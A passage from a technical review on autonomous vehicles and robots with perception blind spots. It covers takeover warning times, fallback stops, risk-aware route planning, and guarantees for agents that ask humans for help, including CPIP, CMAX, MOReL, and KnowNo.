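More recent reviews broadly agree about warnings but differ about traffic. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, associates warnings with much shorter response times. It also associates heavier traffic with faster responses, whereas the few direct comparisons that Zhang and colleagues found showed drivers responding about half a second more slowly in traffic.

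A handover continues after the driver's first movement. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) counts a driver as having responded once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10%, but the driver may still not understand the surrounding traffic at that point. The review therefore divides the warning time into the time a driver needs to respond and a buffer for completing the manoeuvre safely.

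In ten experiments that recommended a warning time, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to respond, and the recommended times left a further 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds, more than three times the response time. Individual recommendations ranged from 7 to 15 seconds.

Allowing only the average response time is still unsafe for slow drivers. In one study that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would need about 8 seconds just to respond. Most of these measurements come from simulators, where a late response can't injure anyone.

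Warning everyone much earlier isn't a complete solution, because drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it. Early warnings make more sense when the end of automated driving is predictable, as in *When there is no rush to take over*, which studies warnings in several stages for cars approaching a planned freeway exit. The timing of a newly detected blind spot is rarely known in advance.

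### What happens if nobody responds

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, lets a car stop itself if its driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The car keeps driving while it warns the driver, and it must intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over ten seconds after the first warning, the car can begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. It turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, until it stops or the driver takes over. After a severe failure, it can begin the manoeuvre immediately.

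If the car can anticipate an event, such as the end of a motorway, it must warn the driver early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver never responds. This is a strategy in Scerri and colleagues' sense, but it ends with the car stopping instead of resuming a journey it wasn't fit to continue.

The fallback works only if the car can still steer and brake competently until it stops. Even then, a car stopped in its lane may block an ambulance, so engineers need to check that the fallback is acceptable in each real situation that could have produced the observation.

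Robots that handle objects can often stop more safely, but not automatically. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) argues that a robot controlled by spoken or written commands should hold still by default when it has no instruction it can carry out. Telling it to do so in its prompt was not enough. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) instead trains the policy to hold its position when the fallback takes over partway through a task. Objects in the robot's grip then ended up 4.8 cm from their starting point in one set of tasks and 3.2 cm in another. With the original policy, objects moved an average of 28.7 cm across a wider set of tests.

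### How much warning a blind-spot predictor must give

If an agent can stop safely and hold its position, it needs almost no warning, because it can stop first and then wait for help. A moving car needs enough time for both the driver's response and the car's own fallback. The figures above give several possible targets:

| What the warning has to allow for | Time needed |
| --- | --- |
| An average response and the average recommended buffer | 8.7 seconds |
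| A slow older driver who was reading, plus a 4-second buffer | 12.0 seconds |
| A 10-second wait, then stopping from 60 km/h | 14.2 seconds |
| A 10-second wait, then stopping from 130 km/h | 19.0 seconds |

The 4-second buffer is the shortest that kept collisions below a chosen limit in one experiment that Liang and colleagues review. The last two rows assume that the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared. So about 9 seconds is a reasonable minimum for handing over to an average driver, and 14 to 19 seconds is a better target if the car must also have time to stop before the danger.

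The blind-spot predictors described so far assess only the current observation. If the car is already in a blind spot when the predictor flags it, the driver gets no advance warning. To give 9 seconds' warning, the predictor would have to estimate whether the car is about to enter a blind spot. In the driving simulator that Cai, Peng and Zhou used for Predictive Preference Learning, the most successful setting forecast 0.4 seconds ahead, or four steps at ten steps a second. A usable handover would require a forecast about 90 steps ahead.

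This would also produce more false alarms. If an ambulance is approaching from behind 10 metres per second faster than the car, the car needs to flag it from about 90 metres away. It would then have to flag every large white vehicle at that distance, including those that turn off before reaching the car.

Sometimes the car can give the human more time to respond, much as Friday did by postponing meetings. Slowing from 100 km/h to 50 km/h doubles the time left before the car reaches a closed lane. But if an ambulance is approaching from behind, slowing down would leave less time before it catches up.

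The earlier cost rule can take the warning time into account. Let r be the probability that the human responds in time, and suppose that the agent carries out its own action if they don't. With p as the probability that this action is unacceptable, the expected cost of a handover is

c + r × eL + (1 − r) × pL.

This is lower than the cost of acting alone, pL, when

p > e + c/(rL).

With the earlier values of L = 100, c = 2 and e = 0.01, the threshold is 0.03 if the human always responds in time, 0.05 if they do so half the time, and 0.21 if they do so one time in ten. In the last case, p = 0.2 is below the threshold, so the agent doesn't involve the human, even though acting alone has an expected loss of 20. When the human is this unlikely to respond in time, the agent needs a response that doesn't depend on them, such as stopping or choosing a route that avoids the state.

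## Planning routes that avoid likely blind spots

An agent that plans ahead can choose a route that avoids a predicted blind spot. This works even when no one is free to help, but the route is usually longer.

Suppose a delivery car has a short route that costs 10. At one crossing on this route, the car's usual action has a 0.05 chance of being wrong, and a mistake there means a loss of 200. A detour with no such crossing costs 16. The car can also take the short route and ask a person what to do at the crossing, which adds 3 to the cost and lowers the chance of a mistake to 0.005.

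| Plan | Expected total | If a query costs 8 | If the risk is 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive straight through | 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Ask at the crossing | 10 + 3 + 0.005 × 200 = 14 | 19 | 14 |
| Take the detour | 16 | 16 | 16 |

With the original figures, the car should ask for help. If the penalty for asking is 8, it should take the detour, and if the risk is only 0.01, it should drive straight through.

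The cost rule for asking gives the same threshold between driving through and asking, a risk of 0.02, but it leaves out the detour. The detour is better than driving through when the risk is above 0.03, and better than asking when a query costs more than 5. The car has to make these comparisons before the road forks, because turning back at the crossing would add part of the short route to the cost of the detour.

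As in the cost rule, the risk in the table is the probability of a mistake on this visit, not the probability that the crossing is a blind spot.

This example adds the expected loss to the cost of the route. A planner can also rule risky states out, however small the risk.

### Putting the task first, with some slack

Adding harm to travel time requires an exchange rate between the two, and people may not have one for a dirty rug and a minute's delay. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, rank the two objectives instead. Their main example is a robot that pushes a box across a room as fast as it can and dirties a rug on the way, because its model leaves out the effect on rugs. The method has three steps:

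1. The agent collects feedback about which actions do harm, either from a person or by exploring in a simulator.
2. A random forest learns to predict the penalty for each action in each state.
3. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected penalty, but considers only policies that do the task almost as well as the best one. The slack is the largest loss of task performance it may accept.

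With a slack of 50% on a minimum task cost of 10, the delivery car has a limit of 15. It therefore couldn't take the detour, which has a task cost of 16, even if the crossing were certain to cause a loss of 200. Asking brings the task cost to 13, which is within the limit. But if a query has a cost of 8 that counts towards the task, asking brings the task cost to 18, which is over the limit. The car then drives straight through, which has the worst expected total of the three plans.

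Saisubramanian and colleagues also show how to calculate the smallest slack that avoids all harm. The planner solves the task, removes every harmful action, solves the task again and takes the difference in cost. For the delivery car, the slack is 16 − 10 = 6. If no solution remains, the harm is unavoidable. The algorithm then returns an infinite slack, and a person has to decide how much to allow.

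They tested the method on two simulated tasks, pushing a box past rugs and driving past puddles without splashing pedestrians. Where the harm was avoidable, the slack needed was typically within 15% of the task's expected cost. As they gradually raised the allowed slack from 40% of the calculated amount, the average penalty tended to fall and the task's cost barely changed.

The planner will use all its slack even for a small gain. Suppose giving up 25% of task performance leaves a penalty of 3, and giving up 50% leaves none. With a slack of 50%, the planner gives up the full 50%, though many users wouldn't want to lose the extra 25% just to remove a penalty of 3.

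The method also enforces the slack one state at a time. The planner allows an action a in state s only if

max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ.

Q₁ is the long-run value of an action for the task, the maximum is over all actions a′, δ is the slack, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. This rule keeps the total loss within δ even if the agent gives something up at every step, but it is stricter than necessary to stay within that limit. With γ = 0.95 and a slack of 6, no single decision may give up more than 0.3. The detour gives up 6 at a single fork, so the rule would reject it.

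For blind spots, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest using the average penalty when one of the agent's states stands for several real ones. Like the blind-spot predictor, the method needs a feature that correlates with the harm. The box-pushing robot became worse at avoiding harm when the researchers removed the floor type from its state.

Ranking the task first is also unsuitable for preventing safety-critical harm, as Saisubramanian and colleagues say in their overview of side effects. A car that ranked its task first would block an ambulance whenever yielding took more time than the slack allowed.

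In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) instead add the two objectives together with fixed weights. A large enough harm can then outweigh any delay, as in the delivery example, but someone has to choose the weights.

### Learning which roads cause failures

The delivery example also assumes that the planner has a risk estimate for each road. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) describes a system, CPIP, that learns these estimates as a robot drives.

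CPIP represents the world as a map of places joined by stretches of road or corridor. Each stretch has an expected travel time and a probability that the robot will get through. The planner also includes failure states, each with a recovery time. If a stretch takes 20 seconds and has a 10% chance of a failure that takes 300 seconds to recover from, the possible failure adds 30 seconds to the stretch's expected time. The planner searches for the route with the lowest expected total time.

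The system predicts failures from camera images in two stages:

- **Errors in perception.** A neural network examines small patches of the image and predicts where the robot will misjudge distances. During training, a depth camera supplies the correct distances, so nobody has to label the images.
- **Failures of the task.** Two more networks look at the suspicious patches and estimate whether the robot will crash or get stuck. One considers all the patches together and the other considers each patch separately. The system predicts a failure only if both networks find a reason for one.

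Crashes are too rare to provide enough data to train a network that works directly from whole images, but misjudged distances are much more common. In a test without the first stage, the predictor did about as well in familiar surroundings but much worse in new ones.

At the start, every stretch has the same small probability of failure. The system updates this belief each time the robot travels along a stretch:

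l_t = log(p_t / (1 − p_t)) + l_{t−1} − l_0.

Here p_t is the probability of failure predicted on the t-th trip, l_0 is the starting belief and l_t is the belief after the t-th trip. The two beliefs are log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure). The robot can therefore learn that a stretch is dangerous and choose another route before a failure occurs.

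Rabiee and colleagues compared CPIP with a planner that counts past failures on each stretch of a route, so it can avoid a place only after failing there. The failure counts below are based on the number of failures they reported each method avoiding.

| Test | Tasks | Failures with CPIP | Failures with the counting planner | Tasks completed with CPIP | Tasks completed with the counting planner |
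| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated car in a city | 100 | 3 | 17 | 97% | 83% |
| Real robot in a maze | 11 | 0 | 4 | 100% | 73% |
| Real robot on one floor of a building | 20 | 0 | 4 | 100% | 80% |

In simulation, CPIP had 82% fewer failures. The tests on the real robot also suggest that it fails less often, though they involved few failures. CPIP took about as long as a planner that knew the true probability of failure everywhere, except when it entered an unfamiliar area and had to change its route.

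CPIP predicted both recoverable and unrecoverable failures correctly more than 70% of the time. Its errors came mostly from hazards that looked very different from the ones in its training data, and a blind-spot predictor is likely to miss such hazards too.

CPIP learns from failures that a person or a sensor can detect, such as a collision. A car that blocks an ambulance may still complete its route on time. To plan around that kind of mistake, CPIP would need labels from someone who could see that the car should have pulled over.

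### Ruling out moves that the model gets wrong

CPIP estimates how likely a failure is. CMAX, from Vemula, Oza and colleagues (2020), in *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees*, simply steers away from any move whose outcome the robot's model has predicted wrongly. The robot works as follows:

1. It plans a path with its model and takes the first action.
2. It compares the state it reaches with the state the model predicted.
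3. If they differ, it adds that state and action to a list of incorrect transitions.
4. It raises the cost of every transition on the list to |S|, the number of states, and plans again.

All ordinary costs are between 0 and 1, so a path that visits every state once costs at most |S|. The planner will therefore try any path free of known errors before it uses a transition on the list. The robot never corrects its model, since doing so can take far more data than finding another way to the goal.

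Vemula and colleagues prove that the robot reaches its goal within |S|² steps, where |S| is the number of states. If it can search the whole state space before each action, the limit falls to |S|(|X| + 1), where |X| is the number of transitions the model gets wrong. With 100 states and three incorrect transitions, the two limits are 10,000 and 400 steps.

The proof assumes that the robot always has a path to the goal that avoids every transition it has found to be incorrect so far. It also assumes that the robot's initial estimates of the remaining cost are never too high and are consistent with one another.

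In one test, a robot arm had to move a heavy dumbbell past an obstacle, but it planned with a model in which the dumbbell was light. The arm tried to lift the dumbbell over the obstacle, reached the limit of its strength and then went around behind the obstacle instead. This took 36 steps, compared with 26 for a light object. In a simulated test, a gripper pushed a cube among obstacles that were missing from its model. It succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, one fewer than a planner with the correct model. Two methods that tried to learn corrections to the model succeeded in 3 and 10 trials.

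CMAX has to make each kind of mistake at least once, which is acceptable for a failed lift but not for a blocked ambulance. It also detects a mistake only when the outcome visibly differs from the prediction. A car that keeps driving in front of an ambulance ends up where its model predicted, so CMAX would not detect the mistake. A blind-spot predictor could identify such moves before the car makes them, so that the planner can avoid them.

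### Treating the unknown as a dead end

Some agents can't test their moves at all, because they have to learn from a fixed set of recordings. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, make such an agent cautious by changing the MDP in which it plans. Their method first learns a model P̂ of where each action leads. It then divides all pairs of states and actions into known and unknown, and adds an imaginary state called HALT. In the resulting pessimistic MDP, the transition probabilities P̂_p and rewards r_p are:

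- P̂_p(HALT | s, a) = 1 if (s, a) is unknown or s = HALT
- P̂_p(s′ | s, a) = P̂(s′ | s, a) otherwise
- r_p(s, a) = −κ if s = HALT, and r(s, a) otherwise

An unknown action therefore leads to HALT, a state the agent can never leave and in which it loses κ at every step. With κ = 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the total loss is κ/(1 − γ) = 100. HALT exists only in the plan and is there to make the agent choose a policy that avoids unknown actions.

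The method trains four models on the same recordings from different starting points to decide which actions are unknown. If any two models' predictions of where an action leads differ by more than a threshold, the method treats that action as unknown. Kidambi and colleagues note that this flags some actions that the model predicts well, because the agent can't guarantee that those predictions are accurate.

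In return, the agent gets a value for each policy that it can trust. They prove that a policy's value in the pessimistic MDP can exceed its real value only by an amount that depends on the model's errors in the known region and about where the agent starts. If those errors are negligible and the planner is perfect, the learned policy falls short of the best possible policy by at most

(2R_max / (1 − γ)) × E[γ^T].

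R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, and T is the step at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1.3 when T = 500 and 181 when T = 10. The second limit guarantees almost nothing, since no two policies can differ by more than 200. The paper also shows that, in the worst case, no other method that learns only from the recordings could do much better.

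Like ThriftyDAgger's check for unfamiliar states, this one would miss an ambulance that looks like a white car. An engineer could instead use the blind-spot predictor to decide which actions lead to HALT. The threshold would then matter a lot, because every flagged action would count as equally bad. The delivery car would avoid a flagged crossing even if the risk there was 0.01, and would take a detour totalling 16 when driving through had an expected total of 12.

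A more recent method combines a ban with a milder penalty. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a model that gives plausible next states a low score and implausible ones a high score. If even the most plausible next state has a high score, the planner stops the simulated run. Otherwise it continues but subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement among several models about the action's value.

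Their limit on the lost reward has one part for errors in the region where the planner continues and another for the chance that the best policy would enter the region the planner cuts off. On twelve simulated walking and running tasks, the method averaged 80.8 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, slightly above the 80.0 scored by the best earlier method in their comparison.

### When the goal is in the risky region

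Avoidance fails if every route to the goal passes through a predicted blind spot. A car delivering to a hospital entrance, for example, can't avoid places where ambulances are common. The slack calculation then returns infinity, the assumption behind CMAX's guarantee no longer holds, and the best plan in a pessimistic MDP may be never to make the delivery.

*CMAX++* (Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev, 2020) gives two examples of CMAX performing poorly in such cases. In the first, a robot arm has to lift a heavy object onto a higher table repeatedly, but its model treats the object as light. Every path to the table involves lifting, so every path includes a transition that the model gets wrong. CMAX penalises lifting more and more heavily, its plans get worse with each repetition, and sometimes it fails altogether. The same thing happens to a mobile robot on a track with icy patches, where every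 action on the ice has an unexpected result.

CMAX++ lets the planner use moves that the model predicts incorrectly when they lower the cost of reaching the goal. Each time the robot makes such a move, it records the cost of the move plus the estimated cost of reaching the goal from where it actually ends up. The planner uses this figure in place of the model's prediction. Vemula and colleagues prove that as the robot repeats the task, its path approaches the best possible one.

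The drawback is that the robot may need many attempts before these figures are accurate. An adaptive version therefore follows CMAX's plan in early repetitions as long as that plan's estimated cost isn't too much higher, and gradually reduces the difference allowed.

A car can reasonably learn by repetition on ice, but not in front of an ambulance. If the only route goes through a blind spot, the car needs help there. When the detour is removed from the delivery example, asking for help still reduces the expected total from 20 to 14.

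### Why planners choose routes with missed blind spots

A planner chooses the route that its predictor rates best, and a route can rate well because the predictor has missed a danger on it. The more routes the planner has to choose from, the more likely it is to choose one like this.

Suppose a neighbourhood has ten short routes instead of one. Each costs 10 and has its own crossing with a risk of 0.05. At each crossing, the predictor has an independent 10% chance of missing the danger and estimating the risk as zero. A query costs 8, so if the predictor flags all ten crossings, the car takes the detour. But the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The car then takes that route every time, because its estimated cost is 10, although its expected cost is 20. With only one short route, the chance of this would be 10%.

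An engineer who tested the predictor on randomly chosen crossings would measure a miss rate of 10%, but on the short routes the car chose, the miss rate would be 100%. To find out how safe the car is, the engineer has to test the predictor on the routes the planner chooses.

Kidambi and colleagues observed a similar effect when they trained agents in a learned model with no penalty for unknown actions. In three of the four simulated tasks, these agents' performance in the true environment improved at first, then got worse after a few hundred rounds of training. This suggests that the agents had begun to exploit errors in the model. Agents trained in the pessimistic MDP improved almost steadily. Fang and colleagues describe the same tendency for policy improvement to favour actions with little data.

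Pessimism helps only where the agent can tell that it lacks data. A missed blind spot looks familiar to the agent, so the planner does not penalise it. CPIP would eventually learn from a collision on such a route, but if the car's mistake is to hold up an ambulance, CPIP may never receive a signal that something went wrong.

### False alarms that avoidance preserves

An agent that routes around a state wrongly predicted to be a blind spot gets no evidence that its own action there would have been fine. Asking for help in that state would have provided this evidence. Without it, the false alarm can last indefinitely, and the agent takes the detour on every trip.

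Suppose the crossing in the delivery example is actually harmless, but the predictor estimates a risk of 0.05 and a query costs 8. The car takes the detour every day at a cost of 16 when it could drive straight through for 10. It could correct the estimate by taking the short route and asking at the crossing, at an expected cost of 19 per trip by its own estimate. By the earlier calculation, it would need 99 approvals in a row to show that the risk is below 0.03, the point at which driving through beats the detour. This would cost about 300 more than taking the detour 99 times. The car would then save 6 on every trip, so it would recover the extra cost after about 50 more trips.

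CPIP is vulnerable to this problem because it updates its belief about a stretch only when the robot travels along it. Repeated false alarms can also push the belief close to 100%. If the starting belief is 1% and the first reading gives a 70% probability of failure, the belief rises to 70%. A second reading of 70% raises it to 99.8%. The formula treats the two readings as independent evidence, but a reflection that causes one false alarm will probably cause another. As Rabiee and colleagues describe the system, the images affect the belief only when both networks detect a possible failure, so a clear view of the road would not lower it.

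CMAX never removes a transition from its list. In large state spaces, it also penalises the same action in all states within a fixed radius. Vemula and colleagues found that a large radius made the robot slower, because it penalised moves that the model predicted correctly. With a very small radius, the robot had to discover too many incorrect transitions one by one. A blind-spot predictor that generalises from a few objections to all large white vehicles has the same trade-off.

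Conditions can also change while the agent stays away. If a city installs a traffic light at a dangerous crossing, a car that always takes the detour won't detect the change. Engineers can deal with this by sending a supervised car through avoided places from time to time, or by gradually giving old warnings less weight.

### Changing the environment

Sometimes it is easier to make the route safe than to teach the agent to avoid it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, propose that a person make small changes to the agent's surroundings, such as covering a rug or filling a pothole. They cite Amazon, which covered skylights in its warehouses because the glare interfered with its robots. In their method, the person and the agent take turns:

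1. The agent plans its task and shows the person some sample runs.
2. The person estimates how much harm these runs would do. If it is within their tolerance, they stop.
3. Otherwise, they choose the change with the greatest benefit, which is the reduction in harm minus the cost of the change.
4. The agent plans again with an updated map. If it can no longer do the task within its slack, the person rejects the change and tries another.

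The agent doesn't have to know anything about the harm. In one simulation, a robot's state recorded only its location and whether it was pushing a box, not where any rugs were. After watching at most five sample runs, the simulated person could choose a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's route. This worked even when every route crossed the rug, so no plan could have avoided the damage.

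If many agents use the same place, the benefits of making it safer add up while the cost stays the same. Suppose that a warning light costing 400 would reduce the risk at the delivery car's crossing from 0.05 to 0.005. The car could then drive through alone for an expected total cost of 11, which is 3 less than asking for help. The light would recover its cost after 134 trips, which would take more than four months with one car making one trip a day and about two weeks with ten such cars.

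Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people about two such changes and analysed 180 responses for each. About 74% were willing to put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 92.5% were willing to install a pothole sensor in a self-driving car. Of those who were willing, 64% would pay $10 for the sheet and 62% would pay $50 for the sensor. The questions were hypothetical, so fewer people might make these changes in practice.

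The method assumes that the harm isn't safety-critical and that the person can tell from sample runs what the agent will do. It suits fixed hazards such as potholes better than moving ones such as ambulances, because nobody can rearrange a city around each ambulance. A transmitter on the ambulance and a receiver in the car would instead give the car the feature it lacks.

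## What can be guaranteed when an agent may ask for help

An agent that asks for help or avoids risky states will still make some mistakes. Several researchers have proved limits on how many mistakes such an agent will make in any task that meets certain assumptions, but blind spots violate some of those assumptions.

### Surviving every round

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model an agent for which a single mistake can be irreparable. The agent acts for T rounds. In each one:

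1. It observes an input x.
2. It either chooses an action itself or asks a helper, whom the paper calls a mentor. If it asks, it learns the helper's action for x and takes it.
3. The action y has a payoff μ(x, y) between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in this round if none has happened yet.

Multiplying the payoffs gives the agent's chance of getting through all T rounds, and the agent tries to maximize this product with a limited number of queries. Even with a payoff of 0.999 in every round, the agent has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

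The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, so it can learn only from the helper's answers. Its regret is the helper's chance of surviving all T rounds minus the agent's chance. The aim is for both the regret and the query rate to tend to zero as T grows. Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per round tend to zero, which allows any number of terrible mistakes as long as they become rarer.

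To ask less often, the agent has to apply old answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization:

|μ(x, π_m(x)) − μ(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ λ‖x − x′‖.

Here π_m(x) is the helper's action for x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs, and λ is a constant. For example, if the helper brakes for an obstacle 20 metres ahead, braking at 21 metres should be almost as safe as whatever the helper would do there.

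### Why local generalization is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, an agent whose query rate tends to zero has a worst-case regret that tends to 1, the highest possible value. In the worst case, the helper would certainly survive and the agent almost certainly would not. This is true even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

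The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal sections and gives each section its own correct action. An answer in one section doesn't help in any other. Because the sections are narrow, local generalization limits how dangerous a wrong action can be, but the agent makes very many mistakes.

Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, with λ = 1. The agent has no answers for at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess in those, and about 450,000 of its guesses are wrong. On average, a wrong guess has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the agent's chance of making all 450,000 without one is about 1 in 77,000.

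### What changes if the helper's policy is learnable

This construction only works if the helper's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Much better guarantees are possible if the agent knows that the policy belongs to a simpler class, such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance", where the agent only has to learn the distance.

Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension. Both measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers the policies in the class can produce. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also not cluster too heavily in any small region.

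Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues prove that an algorithm can bring both the regret and the query rate towards zero. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks a policy from the class at random, favouring those that have agreed with the helper so far.
2. With a small fixed probability, it asks the helper anyway and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
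3. It checks whether the helper has recommended the chosen policy's action for a similar input before. If not, it asks.
4. If so, it takes the action without help.

The learning in steps 1 and 2 keeps mistakes rare, and the check in step 3 keeps the risk from each one low. With a one-dimensional input, λ = 1 and a million rounds, the agent makes roughly 100 mistakes, each with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Together they add about 1 percentage point to the total risk, and the agent asks for help in roughly 10% of rounds. Over a trillion rounds, the added risk would be about 0.01 percentage points, and the agent would ask in about 1% of rounds. These figures ignore constants and logarithms in the bounds, so they show only how the quantities shrink.

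The guarantee only compares the agent with its helper, so an agent with a reckless helper may be just as reckless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a high-stakes task if no almost perfectly safe helper exists.

### Mistakes with lasting consequences

The 2024 model compares the agent and the helper on the same inputs, so it leaves out how a mistake can lead to worse situations later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to MDPs in which the agent cannot return from some states. In the paper's simplest example, one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent that can learn only by trying the actions has no safe way to find out which is which.

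In the extension, the agent must also earn reward, and regret is the difference between its total and what the helper would have earned from the same starting point. Local generalization now applies to where actions lead, so if two states are similar, the helper's action for one must have similar consequences in the other.

The proof builds on the earlier result. If an algorithm is guaranteed to keep the total added risk of catastrophe below R, its total reward is at most (T + 1)R less than the helper's. With T = 1,000 and R = 0.01, the agent earns at most about 10 points less than the helper, out of a possible 1,000. The average shortfall per step tends to zero as T grows, because R does.

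However, the bounds on the average loss and the query rate can shrink extremely slowly. Both scale roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With ten dimensions, halving the bounds takes about four million times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are.

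### Why answers don't transfer between states that look the same

Both papers assume that the helper's policy is a function of the same input that the agent observes, which does not hold when the agent has a blind spot. The 2025 paper calls this assumption total observability and lists it as a limitation.

A white car and an ambulance produce the same observation o but need different actions. The theorems rely on the helper having a single action π_m(o) for that observation, and no such action exists here.

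The proof still fails if we treat the ambulance and the white car as two separate states. The car measures the distance between them as zero, so local generalization would require driving on to be exactly as safe as pulling over beside the ambulance, whatever the value of λ.

The algorithm would fail predictably. The car asks about a white car, learns that it should drive on, and then treats o as familiar. When it meets an ambulance, it finds an earlier answer at distance zero and drives on. It will occasionally make a random query beside an ambulance, but driving on will still agree with nearly all the answers it has received at o.

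The guarantee would hold if the helper could see only what the car sees. But that helper would also fail to yield to the ambulance, so the car could block it and still have zero regret.

A helper who can see the ambulance is useful only if the car keeps asking for help. Suppose one large white vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance, and failing to yield to one causes a catastrophe 10% of the time. Each encounter without help then carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe. To keep the total risk below about 1%, the car can act alone in only 100 encounters, however many it has in total. It must therefore ask for help in 99% of encounters if it has 10,000, and in 99.99% if it has a million.

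A blind-spot predictor could help here. If blind spots make up 2% of the car's observations and the predictor finds all of them, the car can ask every time it meets one and still learn to act alone elsewhere. Its query rate would settle at about 2% instead of zero. But every blind spot the predictor misses would keep adding to the risk.

### Asking when more than one action is plausible

Conformal prediction instead guarantees a limit on the share of failures, without requiring the agent to learn the helper's policy. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language.

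If a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, a language model lists several possible actions and assigns a confidence to each. KnowNo keeps the actions with high enough confidence. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

Engineers set the cutoff using example situations in which they know the right action:

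1. They collect N examples and choose a failure rate ε that they can accept.
2. For each example, they calculate κ = 1 − (the model's confidence in the right action).
3. They sort these scores from smallest to largest. The score at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ is q̂, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 1 − q̂.

Suppose there are nine examples and ε is 20%. The model's confidence in the right action was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.20. The scores (one minus confidence) run from 0.05 to 0.80, and the required position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. The eighth score is 0.65, so the robot keeps actions with a confidence of at least 0.35. If it has 0.55 confidence in the plastic bowl and 0.40 in the metal one, it keeps both and asks. If it has 0.80 in the plastic bowl and 0.15 in the metal one, it keeps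 only the plastic bowl and acts.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right action with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the new situation and the nine examples all come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions in the ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the robot keeps the right action in the set.

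This argument doesn't require the model's confidence to be calibrated. With a worse model, the sets are larger and the system asks more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main language model with GPT-3.5 in one test, the share of situations needing help rose from 67% to 86%, but the system still met its 85% target for choosing the right plan.

For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each example by the lowest confidence the model had in any of the correct steps, so the guarantee covers the whole task. In both cases, the guarantee assumes that the person always chooses correctly when asked.

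Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots with deliberately ambiguous tasks. They compared it with Simple Set, which adds actions in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a chosen level. They tuned Simple Set to choose the right plan about as often as KnowNo.

| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
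| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen tasks, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo met its target for choosing the right plan in both tests and asked for help less often than Simple Set. The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution, and in the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of tasks.

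### How an average can hide a blind spot

KnowNo also assumes that the text given to the language model describes everything that matters. If the robot's camera system reports a single metal bowl as "bowl", nothing in the text indicates a problem with the instruction. The set then contains one action, and the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave without asking.

The guarantee can still hold, because it allows a share ε of all situations to go wrong and doesn't limit which ones. Suppose the car is calibrated on 1,000 encounters with large white vehicles, including one with an ambulance, and always assigns 0.99 confidence to driving on and 0.01 to pulling over. With ε = 5%, the cutoff is 0.99, so the car never asks. It is right 99.9% of the time, above the 95% target, but it never yields to an ambulance.

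Reducing ε changes nothing until it falls below about 0.2%. The cutoff then drops to 0.01, every set contains both actions, and the car asks about every large white vehicle. No setting makes it ask only about ambulances, because it is equally confident with ambulances and with other large white vehicles.

### When deployment differs from calibration

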